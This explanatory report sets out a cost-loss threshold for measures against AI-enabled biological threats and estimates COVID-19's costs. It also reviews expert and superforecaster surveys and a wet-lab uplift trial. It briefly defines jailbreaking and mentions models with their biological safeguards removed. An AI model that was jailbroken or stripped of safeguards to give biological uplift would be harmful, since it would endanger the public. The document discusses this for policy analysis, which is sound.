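# The costs of underreacting and overreacting to AI-enabled biological threats: estimates and action thresholds

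## The two errors and the probability at which acting pays

AI-enabled biological threats are dangers from pathogens or toxins that the use of AI makes more likely or more severe. The worst case in most discussions is an engineered pandemic, caused by a pathogen that people made or modified. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system increases a person's ability to complete a task, and they disagree about how much uplift an attacker would get.

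Governments and companies can choose from several kinds of measure. In synthesis screening, sellers of custom DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are. Model evaluations test whether an AI system gives users dangerous uplift. Model restrictions limit the questions a model answers, the people who may use it, the data developers train it on, or the publication of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Slower research means pauses, delays or extra approvals in AI or biology.

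These measures all take money or time, and nobody knows in advance whether an attack will come, so a decision-maker can make two kinds of error. Underreaction is failing to take a measure that would have prevented a loss larger than its cost. Overreaction is taking a measure against a threat that would not have materialised, or that the measure would not have stopped. Many people think underreaction is much worse, because a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars and a safeguard costs a small fraction of that.

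Both labels describe outcomes, and a good decision can have a bad outcome. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi report in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that doctors often make this point, so the outcome alone does not show whether a more formal method would have done better. A country that pays for screening for thirty years and never faces an attack has overreacted in the sense above, but it may still have been right to pay. At the outset, it needed some idea of how probable an attack had to be for the payment to make sense.

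### The decision table

Four quantities are enough for a first answer:

- C, the annual cost of the measure;
- L, the loss if the event happens;
- r, the risk reduction share, which is the fraction of the event's probability that the measure removes;
- p, the annual probability of the event if nobody takes the measure.

The decision-maker either takes the measure or does not, and the event either would or would not have occurred without it. These combinations give four possible costs.

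| | Event would have occurred | Event would not have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | C + (1 − r)L | C |
| **Do not act** | L | 0 |

The top-left entry is an average. If r is 10%, the measure prevents the event in one case out of ten, and the only cost is C. In the other nine, the event happens anyway, and the cost is C plus all of L.

Someone who acts pays C for certain and still faces a reduced chance of the loss, so the expected expense is C + p(1 − r)L. Someone who does nothing expects to lose pL. Acting is the cheaper course when pL is larger than C + p(1 − r)L, and after cancelling the common terms the rule is:

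**act if p × r × L > C**

Dividing both sides by rL gives the action threshold, or break-even probability:

**p\* = C / (rL)**

The measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost when p is above p\*. The benefit-cost ratio (expected losses avoided divided by cost) is prL/C, which equals p/p\*.

The table also puts a number on the asymmetry between the two errors. In the left-hand column, failing to act costs L where acting would have cost C + (1 − r)L, a difference of rL − C. In the right-hand column, acting costs C where doing nothing would have cost nothing. The loss ratio divides the first difference by the second:

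**R = (rL − C) / C**

Since R = rL/C − 1, and rL/C is the reciprocal of p\*, p\* = 1/(1 + R). Anyone who says that underreaction is 99 times as bad as overreaction is therefore implying that the measure pays at any annual probability above 1%. If rL is smaller than C, then R is negative and p\* exceeds 100%, so the measure would lose money even if an attack were certain.

### Two worked examples

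COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars, so neither value of L below is fanciful. The other figures are illustrative.

| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the event happens (L) | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Annual cost (C) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Risk reduction share (r) | 10% | 1% |
| Average loss averted per event (rL) | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Loss ratio (R) | 999 | 9 |
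| Action threshold (p\*) | 0.1% a year | 10% a year |

At the threshold probability, a measure's cost equals the losses it averts on average over a long enough period. For the first measure, the threshold is one event per thousand years on average. Over that time it costs $1 trillion and averts an average of $1 trillion, a tenth of a $10 trillion loss. For the second, the threshold is one event per ten years, over which it costs $10 billion and averts an average of $10 billion, 1% of a $1 trillion loss. A forecaster who puts the annual chance of an attack at 1% should buy the first measure, which averts an average of $10 in losses per dollar spent, and reject the second, which averts 10 cents.

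For the second measure, L is a thousand times C, so comparing the two directly, as the popular argument does, suggests that a 0.1% chance is enough to justify it. The true threshold is 10%, a hundred times higher. For the first measure, the direct comparison gives a threshold ten times too low. In each case the error is a factor of 1/r, because the measure would prevent only a fraction r of the loss L.

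*On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) makes the same correction for users of weather forecasts. It splits the loss into a part that precautions can prevent and a part that they cannot. If the event happens, the user suffers the second part whether or not they acted, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the user should act when the probability exceeds C divided by the preventable part alone. For biological threats, much of the argument is then about the size of r rather than the size of a pandemic, and r is harder to observe.

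### Where the rule comes from

Meteorologists had the rule first and call it the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström's 1922 paper *On the effectivity of weather warnings*. A road authority can pay C to grit the roads, or do nothing and risk losing L if ice forms. It should grit when the probability of ice exceeds C/L. Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that this is the best policy over many repeated decisions.

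The simple version assumes that the precaution works every time. Richardson also gives a general version in which each of the four cells has its own expense. With the entries in the table above, its threshold is C/(rL). He lists ratios from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on an aircraft, and 0.125 for winter road gritting. These thresholds are per occasion and a pandemic threshold is per year, so the comparison is rough, but many ordinary businesses have reason to act on chances of a few per cent.

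Pauker and Kassirer's *Therapeutic Decision Making: A Cost-Benefit Analysis* (New England Journal of Medicine, 1975) reached the same formula in medicine. It considers a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient is ill. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes the trade-off as one between "refraining from the treatment when the disease is there" and treating when it is not. Pauker and Kassirer call the net benefit of treating a sick patient B and the net harm of treating a healthy one H. *The threshold model revisited*, by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), writes the resulting treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which is the same as 1/(1 + R) with R = B/H.

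Djulbegovic and colleagues then derive a more specific form of the threshold: the harm of treatment divided by the product of its relative risk reduction and the morbidity of the disease. This is equivalent to C/(rL). They also multiply the harm by a weight for how much the patient minds it compared with the disease. If a government likewise gave a dollar of lost research twice the weight of a dollar of pandemic damage, its threshold would double.

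A later paper by the same pair, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of running a test first. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold and treat without testing if it is above a higher one. The test is worth its risks only between the two. Model evaluations are similar to that test. An evaluation doesn't reduce risk by itself, but it is worth running when the result could change what a developer does next. Any share of risk reduction should therefore be credited to the evaluation and the restriction that follows it together.

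Carter presents the rule for icy roads as a way to minimise expense in the long run, and a road authority has many winter nights over which good and bad luck can even out. A government preparing for an engineered pandemic can't rely on this averaging, because the catastrophe is rare and may never happen. Carter notes that an operator with limited capital, who could not survive a bad run, would sensibly take precautions more often than the rule recommends. Richardson reaches a similar result by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person affected. Risk-averse users, whom he takes to be the majority, act at probabilities below C/L. This is a fair argument for treating p\* as too high when the loss would be ruinous.

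The rule also needs reliable probabilities, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters check this against their record and correct for any bias. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics, so an estimate of p may be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone noticing. The threshold is still useful because it is easier to judge whether an attack is likelier than, say, one in a thousand a year than to estimate how likely it is. Gouvernet and colleagues point out that Pauker and Kassirer thought their model usable without exact values, provided that the analyst varies the inputs and checks whether the decision changes.

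### Which probability to count

Some biological risk would exist without AI. A measure aimed only at AI cannot remove that risk, so a calculation of its benefit should include only the probability that AI adds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1% a year, and that it would be 0.95% if AI gave nobody any uplift. AI then adds 0.05 percentage points. The first measure in the table has a threshold of 0.1%. If that measure is a restriction on chatbots, its threshold should be compared with the 0.05 points that AI adds, and the restriction costs $1 billion a year but saves only $500 million. Comparing the threshold with the full 1% would make the restriction look worthwhile when it isn't. For synthesis screening, the relevant figure is its share of the full 1%, because sellers check orders whether or not an AI system helped the customer prepare them.

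The risk reduction share, r, has to be a fraction of the same probability it multiplies. If r is a fraction of the AI-added probability, it should multiply the 0.05 points. Some analysts may instead state r as a fraction of the total probability. In that case r already includes the discount for non-AI risk, and reducing p as well would apply that discount twice.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related error in medicine, where an outcome such as a blood clot sometimes both defines the disease and measures its harm, so analysts count it once in the probability and again in the loss. For biological threats, the error to watch for is defining the event differently in the probability, p, and the loss, L. If p is the chance that somebody attempts an attack, L must be the average loss over all attempts, including those that fail or infect a handful of people. If p is the chance of a pandemic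 that kills millions, L must be the average loss from pandemics of that size. Pairing the probability of an attempt with the loss from a global pandemic inflates the case for acting, possibly by a great deal, and the mistake is easy to make when the two numbers come from different studies.

### Deaths, illness and money in one sum

The formulas work only if C and L are in the same unit. Gouvernet and colleagues call the use of a common unit an important advantage of cost-benefit analysis, but concede that every method of expressing costs and benefits is open to criticism.

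The benefit side uses the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. A 0.1% annual chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, but the actual loss is zero in nearly every year and a thousand times the expected figure in the rare year when the event happens.

Deaths may make up most of L in a severe pandemic. Economists convert them to money using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one death. In an example published by Tudor Rose, one million people are each willing to pay $50 a year to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $50 million and prevent ten deaths, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012.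 At the current figure, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, excluding economic losses such as factory closures. However, the method is meant for small risks spread over many people, and it may not be valid for an event that could kill a noticeable share of them.

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life weighted by the health in which a person lives it. Ten years at half of full health count as five QALYs. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* uses this idea to adjust life expectancy for quality of life. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) gives dollar values for both a statistical life and a QALY. The choice between them matters most for a disease that kills mainly old people, because QALYs count the years each person had left and so produce a smaller L than a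 single value applied equally to every death.

Some people reject these conversions. Zhu and colleagues give loss of life as an example of something dollars cannot express. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting money values on certain health effects of ozone and small particulate matter because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) observes that the agency in effect decided to give those effects no monetary value. An analyst who leaves deaths out of L for the same reason gets a smaller L and a higher threshold without reducing the uncertainty.

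Estimates of C, the cost of acting, also leave things out. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* recasts the fable as a cost-loss table, in which C is the cost to the villagers of each run to the hillside. Most of it is opportunity cost, the value of the work they would otherwise have done. Much of the cost of model restrictions and slower research may also be opportunity cost, from experiments that scientists delay or never run, and no budget records it. Leaving it out makes p\* too low. The table also omits the cost of lost trust in the fable, where the villagers stop coming after enough false alarms and the precaution no longer works when the wolf does arrive.

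## What COVID-19 cost in lives and money

Most attempts to estimate L begin with COVID-19, because it is recent and researchers have counted its deaths and costs in great detail. Governments had reported 7.0 million deaths by the end of 2023, but the World Health Organization (WHO) now estimates the true toll at 22.1 million. Estimates of the financial cost differ even more, mainly because they include different kinds of loss.

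### How many people died

Reported COVID-19 deaths miss people who died of the disease without being tested, and people who died of something else because hospitals were full. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. In countries with good death registration, they can model the expected number and subtract it from the recorded total. Many countries lack the monthly death counts needed for this calculation.

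Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, 2.74 times the reported toll, with a 95% interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million. The estimate is close to the 14.9 million in the WHO's first release, reported in PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). The team had national monthly data for only 100 countries, including 6 of the 47 in the WHO's Africa region. For most of the others, they used a statistical model that predicts deaths using factors such as the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that came back positive and the strictness of containment. India alone accounts for 4.74 million of the excess deaths, with an interval of 3.31 to 6.45 million because the team had data from only 17 of India's 36 states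 and territories. Estimates can also be wrong for countries with good records. The default method gave Germany 195,000 excess deaths, and the team cut this to 122,000 after finding that the model had set the expected number of deaths too low.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington got a higher figure for the same two years. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) put excess deaths at 18.2 million, with an interval of 17.1 to 19.6 million. It combined six models of expected deaths and used a regression to fill in the countries without data. IHME's *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* (2024) later lowered the total to 15.9 million, with 5.89 million in 2020 and 9.97 million in 2021. The revised total is below the original interval,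 which was therefore too narrow.

Journalists at The Economist built a machine-learning model that estimates excess deaths for every country on every day from more than 100 indicators, and they use official excess-death figures wherever those exist. Their first central estimate, which ThePrint reported in May 2021, was 10.2 million. The Economist (2021) had raised it to 15.2 million by September, and the model's estimate for the period up to 27 December 2021 was 18.0 million. Part of the rise came from further deaths as the pandemic continued. The model's intervals are much wider than IHME's, and in hindsight the wider intervals seem the better judgement.

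WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) gives the newest global count, which extends the period to the end of 2023. It estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, including 10.4 million in 2021 and 3.3 million in 2023. WHO now puts deaths in 2020 at 6.2% above the expected level, down from the 8% estimated by Msemburi and colleagues. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), by IHME's researchers, counts only deaths from the disease itself and estimates 18.0 million for 2020 to 2023. This narrower definition explains some of the gap between the two totals, and the different models probably explain some of it too.

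| Estimate | Period | Deaths (millions) | 95% interval (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Msemburi and colleagues, for the WHO | 2020–21 | 14.8 | 13.2–16.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, at IHME | 2020–21 | 18.2 | 17.1–19.6 |
| IHME's 2024 revision | 2020–21 | 15.9 | 5.5–6.4 for 2020; 9.3–10.9 for 2021 |
| The Economist | 2020 to 27 December 2021 | 18.0 | 12.9–21.0 |
| WHO, 2026 revision | 2020–23 | 22.1 | – |
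| IHME, deaths from COVID-19 itself | 2020–23 | 18.0 | 17.2–18.7 |

### Lost output, illness and schooling

The best-known estimate of the pandemic's cost covers only the United States. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, Cutler and Summers (2020) added three kinds of health loss to a Congressional Budget Office projection of $7.6 trillion in lost output over ten years. They expected 625,000 deaths and valued each at $7 million. They assumed that about a third of the survivors of severe disease would have lasting damage, which would reduce their remaining quality-adjusted life by 35%. They also counted 80 million more people with anxiety or depression, at $20,000 each for one year.

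These were forecasts, made seven months into the pandemic. Eighteen months later, Bruns and Teran (2022) recalculated the cost in *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. They also estimated about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion, but the agreement is largely a coincidence.

| US losses ($ trillion) | Cutler and Summers | Bruns and Teran |
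|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 7.6 | 1.3–2.4 |
| Cost of relief spending | – | 1.0–1.9 |
| Lost schooling | – | 0.8–1.7 |
| Deaths | 4.4 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Long-term physical illness | 2.6 | 0.8–2.9 |
| Mental illness | 1.6 | 2.3–6.3 |
| Total | 16.1 | 10–22 |

The estimate of lost output fell by about three quarters because the economy, helped by a large stimulus, recovered faster than the budget office had expected. Bruns and Teran therefore had to estimate the cost of the stimulus. Congress had allocated $4.6 trillion, but most of it was cash transferred from future taxpayers to people in 2020 and 2021, which uses up no goods or services. They counted the $0.5 trillion spent on goods and services, plus $0.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion for the economic activity that the eventual taxes will discourage. For schooling, they assumed that pupils lost the equivalent of four to eight months of learning.

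The estimated cost of physical illness is based on 15 to 53 million cases of long COVID at an average of $55,000 each. The estimated cost of mental illness is the largest after deaths and also the least certain. It is based on 60 to 160 million additional cases of anxiety, depression and eating disorders, each lasting two years and costing $20,000 a year, and a person with all three conditions is counted three times.

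The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated the global loss, but only of output. In January 2021, DW reported the IMF's estimate of $22 trillion for 2020 to 2025, measured against pre-pandemic forecasts. A year later, the IMF's managing director put the loss at $12.5 trillion by 2024 and warned that the Omicron variant would raise it, according to Republic World's *IMF chief says global economy to lose $12.5 trillion in output* (2022). Days afterwards, *A Disrupted Global Recovery* (Gopinath, 2022), by the IMF's deputy head, raised the estimate to $13.8 trillion through 2024. The later estimates cover one year less, but most of the drop from $22 trillion reflects a better recovery than the IMF had forecast.

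USC Schaeffer Center's *COVID-19's Total Cost to the U.S. Economy Will Reach $14 Trillion* (2023) estimates the economic toll at $14 trillion by the end of 2023, six to eleven times Bruns and Teran's figure for lost output. It attributes most of the toll to workplace absences and to sales lost when people stopped shopping in person, flying and gathering. The USC team wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2023) that output over the four years would be about $103 trillion, compared with $117 trillion without the pandemic. The $117 trillion averages $29 trillion a year, but annual US GDP was only about $21 trillion when the pandemic began. The team must be measuring something broader than GDP, so its $14 trillion is not comparable with the other two estimates.

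### The same deaths at two prices

Cutler and Summers put a dollar value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, while Bruns and Teran used quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) lost. Most of the people who died were old, so the QALY method gives a lower value. The calculation below uses 1.1 million American deaths, the lower of Bruns and Teran's two totals.

The estimated cost of the 1.1 million U.S. COVID-19 deaths depends on the value assigned to a statistical life. Cutler and Summers use $7 million, which gives a total of $7.7 trillion. The $10 million they describe as usual in environmental and health policy gives $11 trillion, and the Department of Transportation's current figure of $14.2 million gives $15.6 trillion.

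Under the QALY method, Bruns and Teran value each quality-adjusted life year lost at $500,000 and discount future years at 3% a year. In their pessimistic case for the victims' prior health, each victim would have lived 10 more years at a quality weight of 0.7. Discounting reduces the 10 years to 8.53, and multiplying by 0.7 leaves 5.97 QALYs, so a death costs $2.99 million. If the victims were instead as healthy as other people their age, they would have lived 14.4 more years at a weight of 0.81. That is 11.56 years after discounting, or 9.36 QALYs, so a death costs $4.68 million.

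| Method | Value per death | 1.1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs, victims in poor health | $2.99 million | $3.3 trillion |
| QALYs, victims in average health for their age | $4.68 million | $5.1 trillion |
| Statistical life, Cutler and Summers's value | $7 million | $7.7 trillion |
| Statistical life, usual policy value in 2020 | $10 million | $11 trillion |
| Statistical life, current transport value | $14.2 million | $15.6 trillion |

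The same deaths are therefore valued at between $3.3 trillion and $15.6 trillion, depending on the method. The two methods give much closer values for people in middle age. Someone with 40 years left at a quality weight of 0.85 would lose 19.6 discounted QALYs, worth $9.8 million, compared with the flat $10 million. For a disease that killed mainly young adults, a group the 1918 influenza hit unusually hard, the QALY method could give the higher total, since 50 years at a weight of 0.9 are worth $11.6 million.

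Bruns and Teran defend their switch to QALYs by arguing that the value of a statistical life is the right measure when nobody knows who will die, and that by 2022 the ages of the dead were known. By that reasoning, a planner preparing for a future engineered pandemic should use the value of a statistical life, since nobody can know whom it would kill. Replacing their QALY values with $14.2 million per death, and changing nothing else, raises the US total from $10–22 trillion to $22–35 trillion.

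Worldwide deaths are harder to price. At $14.2 million each, 22.1 million deaths would cost $314 trillion, which is well over twice what the world produces in a year and more than people could have paid to avoid them. One solution is to scale the value to average world income, roughly a sixth of the American level, and apply it to everyone equally. Some people will object to valuing an American life at a sixth of what American regulators use. With this scaling, each death costs $2.4 million and the total is $52 trillion. Scaling the QALY values in the same way gives $11 trillion to $17 trillion, generously assuming that victims elsewhere had as few years left as Americans did.

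### Can COVID-19 stand in for an attack?

Critics of lockdowns say that these totals combine harm done by the virus with harm done by governments. In rich countries, the virus caused most of the deaths. Across 40 industrialised countries in the first year, deaths that authorities assigned to COVID-19 equalled 89% of excess deaths, according to *Lessons learned and lessons missed*. A US study by Chan and colleagues, cited in *Mixed effects modelling of excess mortality and COVID-19 lockdowns in Thailand*, attributes 83% of excess deaths in 2020 to direct effects. The virus's share of deaths worldwide is less clear. Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026) quotes the WHO's view that strained health care caused a high proportion of indirect deaths in 2021. Excess deaths are also a net figure, and the WHO's estimates allow for the car crashes and workplace accidents that restrictions prevented, according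 to CIDRAP's *WHO notes 15 million excess deaths over 2 COVID years*.

Nobody has divided the economic damage as neatly between the virus and the response, since people would have avoided restaurants and airports even without orders. Calculating L doesn't require that division, because a measure that prevents a pandemic also averts the losses from the response. Gopinath adds that the losses would have been much worse without the scientific, medical and policy response. The critics are right that L will be smaller if governments handle the next pandemic better. Cutler and Summers calculated that testing and contact tracing would return about 30 times their cost. Bruns and Teran assume that a future natural pandemic would be less deadly and that lessons from COVID-19 would halve the other costs, and they still estimate a loss of at least $5 trillion for the United States.

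They also say that cutting the chance of a future pandemic by "just 1%" is worth at least $50 billion. This is correct if "1%" means one percentage point, but a reader could easily take it to mean 1% of the existing risk. On the same assumptions, removing 1% of a 2% annual risk is worth $1 billion a year.

Cutler and Summers's $7.6 trillion can fairly be criticized for leaving out the recovery in output, which Bruns and Teran's lower figure reflects. In January 2022 the IMF forecast that advanced economies would return to their pre-pandemic trend that year, in figures the World Economic Forum (2022) republished. But returning to trend does not make up for the output lost in the meantime, and many countries did not return to trend. The Policy Center for the New South notes that the IMF expected most countries to have a lower GDP in 2024 than it had projected in January 2020, with the United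 States among the few exceptions. An American estimate of lost output, scaled up to the world, would therefore be too low.

These estimates may also count some losses twice. The value of a statistical life already includes much of what people would have earned and enjoyed, so adding the lost output of the dead counts some of their earnings again. This can't matter much in Bruns and Teran's estimate, because lost output of every kind is only about an eighth of the total. It could matter more in Cutler and Summers's, where lost output is nearly half the total, although most of that loss came from living people who stopped working or spending. The cost assigned to mental illness also overlaps with other costs, because some of the distress came from lost income and bereavement, which are already counted elsewhere.

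For AI-enabled threats, the most important doubt is whether the costs of a natural pandemic can be used to estimate those of a deliberate one. An attacker's pathogen might be far worse than COVID-19, and Bruns and Teran ask readers to imagine one with ten times the fatality rate. An attack might also bring costs that a natural outbreak doesn't, such as retaliation against a suspected state, or it might end after a few cases. People who use COVID-19 as a benchmark can reply that they are estimating the cost of an event of a given size, and that a pandemic that kills 20 million people does broadly similar damage whatever its origin. This reply works only if p is the probability of an attack that reaches that size, and no such attack has been recorded.

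### The anthrax letters

Recorded biological attacks have been small. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had acted alone. However, he died before any trial, and a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence could not settle the matter by itself.

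The deaths come to $71 million at the value of a statistical life currently used in transport policy. Cleanup cost much more. The main mail-sorting centre in Washington was shut for about two years and cost about $130 million to decontaminate, and the FBI put the total damage above $1 billion. In response, US civilian biodefence spending rose from well under $1 billion in the 2001 fiscal year to several billion a year, totalling tens of billions over the following decade. Some of that increase was due to the attacks of 11 September, a week before the first anthrax letters.

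Sceptics think new threats should be judged against past attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest bioterrorist attack in American history. The largest by number of victims, in Oregon in 1984, made 751 people ill and killed nobody. One attack costing $1 billion every 25 years means an expected loss of $40 million a year, so even a measure that stopped every such attack would be worth at most that much. The $1 billion measure that cuts risk by 10%, which looked worthwhile against a $10 trillion pandemic, would avert only $100 million per attack and could never recover its cost. Sceptics can also argue that the biodefence boom is itself an overreaction.

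The other side answers that anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the letters could never have caused a pandemic, and that a short run of small events is weak evidence about the risk of a rare large one. In 2019, an estimate of a new coronavirus's death toll based on the 2003 SARS outbreak, which killed fewer than 800 people, would have been too low by a factor of more than 20,000. The absence of a pandemic-scale attack since 1945 does not rule out a substantial risk either. If the chance of one had been 1% each year, there would still have been a 45% chance of seeing none in eighty years.

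Both sides are partly right, because they are using different events. The record of small attacks is evidence about how often attackers try and how often they fail, which bears on p. COVID-19 is evidence about L once an outbreak has become a pandemic. Estimating the average loss per attack requires both, along with the fraction of attacks that become pandemics. If a small attack costs $1 billion and a COVID-sized one costs $16 trillion, the two contribute equally to the average when one attack in 16,000 becomes a pandemic. If the fraction is one in a thousand, the average loss is about $17 billion, nearly all of it from a kind of attack that has not happened yet. A record of a few dozen attacks is too small to distinguish between those fractions.

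Biodefence spending is hard to classify in this calculation. Money spent on vaccines and laboratories counts towards C for the later measures it paid for. But if even a small attack reliably triggers tens of billions of dollars in spending that a calmer government would not have chosen, preventing the attack saves that money too. The spending that sceptics complain about would then add to L.

### Values of L for one COVID-sized event

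A government deciding for its own citizens should use a national figure, and an international body should use a worldwide one. The worldwide rows below are probably too low because they omit illness and lost schooling, which make up nearly half of Bruns and Teran's total for the United States. Europe's loss would be of the same order as the American one. *Beyond death counts* (2026) estimates 1.54 million excess deaths in 28 European countries from 2020 to 2023, and in its work on synthesis screening, RAND Europe assumes €12–28 trillion in harm to the EU. The rows use dollars from different years, but this matters little compared with the other differences between them.

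| Scope | What L includes | L ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lost output only | 1.3–2.4 |
| United States | All losses, for a milder pandemic and a better response | At least 5 |
| United States | All losses, with deaths priced by QALYs | 10–22 |
| United States | All losses, with deaths at $14.2 million each | 22–35 |
| World | Lost output only | 13.8 |
| World | Lost output, plus deaths priced by income-scaled QALYs | 25–31 |
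| World | Lost output, plus deaths at $2.4 million each | 66 |

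## What experts and forecasters expect

Researchers can estimate L from a past pandemic, but no known attack has caused one, so for p they ask people to guess. Some surveys cover specialists in biology and biosecurity, and others cover superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the two most recent surveys, the median estimate for the chance of a large human-caused epidemic is about 0.3% a year.

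### The 2025 study

The largest survey on AI-enabled biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which covers large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. About three in five said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

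The institute asked for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that risk would change in thirteen scenarios, each assuming that LLMs had reached some capability. In one scenario, an LLM had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. The estimated risk rose by a similar amount in several other scenarios.

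| What respondents assumed | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. This matters because superforecasters don't have careers in biosecurity that could lead them to take the threat more seriously, and because the two groups have disagreed widely in other surveys.

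The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, although it is often compared with the 1.5%. It assumes that several measures are in place. Developers would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer what its developer meant it to refuse. Major economies would have to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen both customers and orders. Together, these measures would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or 68%.

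The 68% reduction in risk comes from screening and model restrictions together, so it can't be credited to either alone. If the two worked independently and equally well, each would remove about 43% of the risk. But one could also remove 60% and the other only 20% of what remains. If screening were the weaker measure, crediting it with the whole 68% would overstate its benefit more than threefold.

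The share of risk removed also depends on which risk it is measured against. The AI scenario adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the bundle removes 0.85 points, equal to 89% of that increase. But screening would also stop some attackers who never used AI, so part of the 0.85 points may come out of the baseline. If so, the bundle removes less than 89% of the AI-added risk.

### A test that AI had already passed

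The median respondent expected LLMs to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, researchers at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, showed that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks LLMs had probably also reached a second capability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

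One interpretation is that the annual risk is now 1.5%. TIME read it roughly that way, reporting in its headline that current AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

The arithmetic of conditional forecasts suggests more caution. Let q be the probability a respondent gave to an LLM passing the test by early 2026, the date the scenario assumed, and let x be the risk if none did. A consistent respondent's baseline is then an average of the two cases:

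**0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × x**

Since x can't be negative, q can't be more than 20%. Someone who gave 1.5% was therefore picturing an unlikely world, in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected. The two medians may come from different people, so this is only a guide to how a typical respondent reasoned.

When the unlikely result occurs, that person can revise either of two beliefs. They may decide that AI is advancing faster than they thought and that models in 2028 will be more dangerous than they had assumed, so their forecast could rise above 1.5%. Or they may decide that the test was easier than it looked and is a poor sign of what an amateur could do in a laboratory, in which case the forecast should fall back towards 0.3%. The study can't show which revision is right, because respondents answered before they knew the result. The institute told TIME that it planned to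 question the same experts again.

### A newer survey, and a trial that surprised most forecasters

A later survey by the institute gives some evidence on this point. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Planning for the survey began in August 2025, so everyone answered after SecureBio had published its result. The question was slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and "human-caused" covered accidents as well as attacks.

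The median was again 0.3%. If forecasters had responded to the virology test as the 2025 study implied they would, the median should have been closer to 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the panels differed and some respondents may not have heard about the test, but it is some evidence against treating 1.5% as a settled estimate of today's risk.

Parry and colleagues also report that a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap between the quartiles. The first measure in the worked examples, which has a threshold of 0.1% a year, would clearly waste money at the lower-quartile estimate and return ten times its cost at the upper-quartile estimate.

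The median doesn't show this disagreement. For decisions about money, the mean is arguably a better summary because expected losses depend on the average probability. The quartiles imply a mean of at least 0.33%, and the true mean is probably higher because the top quarter of answers can range from 1% to 100%.

The main purpose of the survey was to test forecasts against the results of a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use LLMs, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

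Those percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a modest uplift, and it tested models from the summer of 2025. Its result is still hard to reconcile with the belief that LLMs had already made novices several times more capable at laboratory work.

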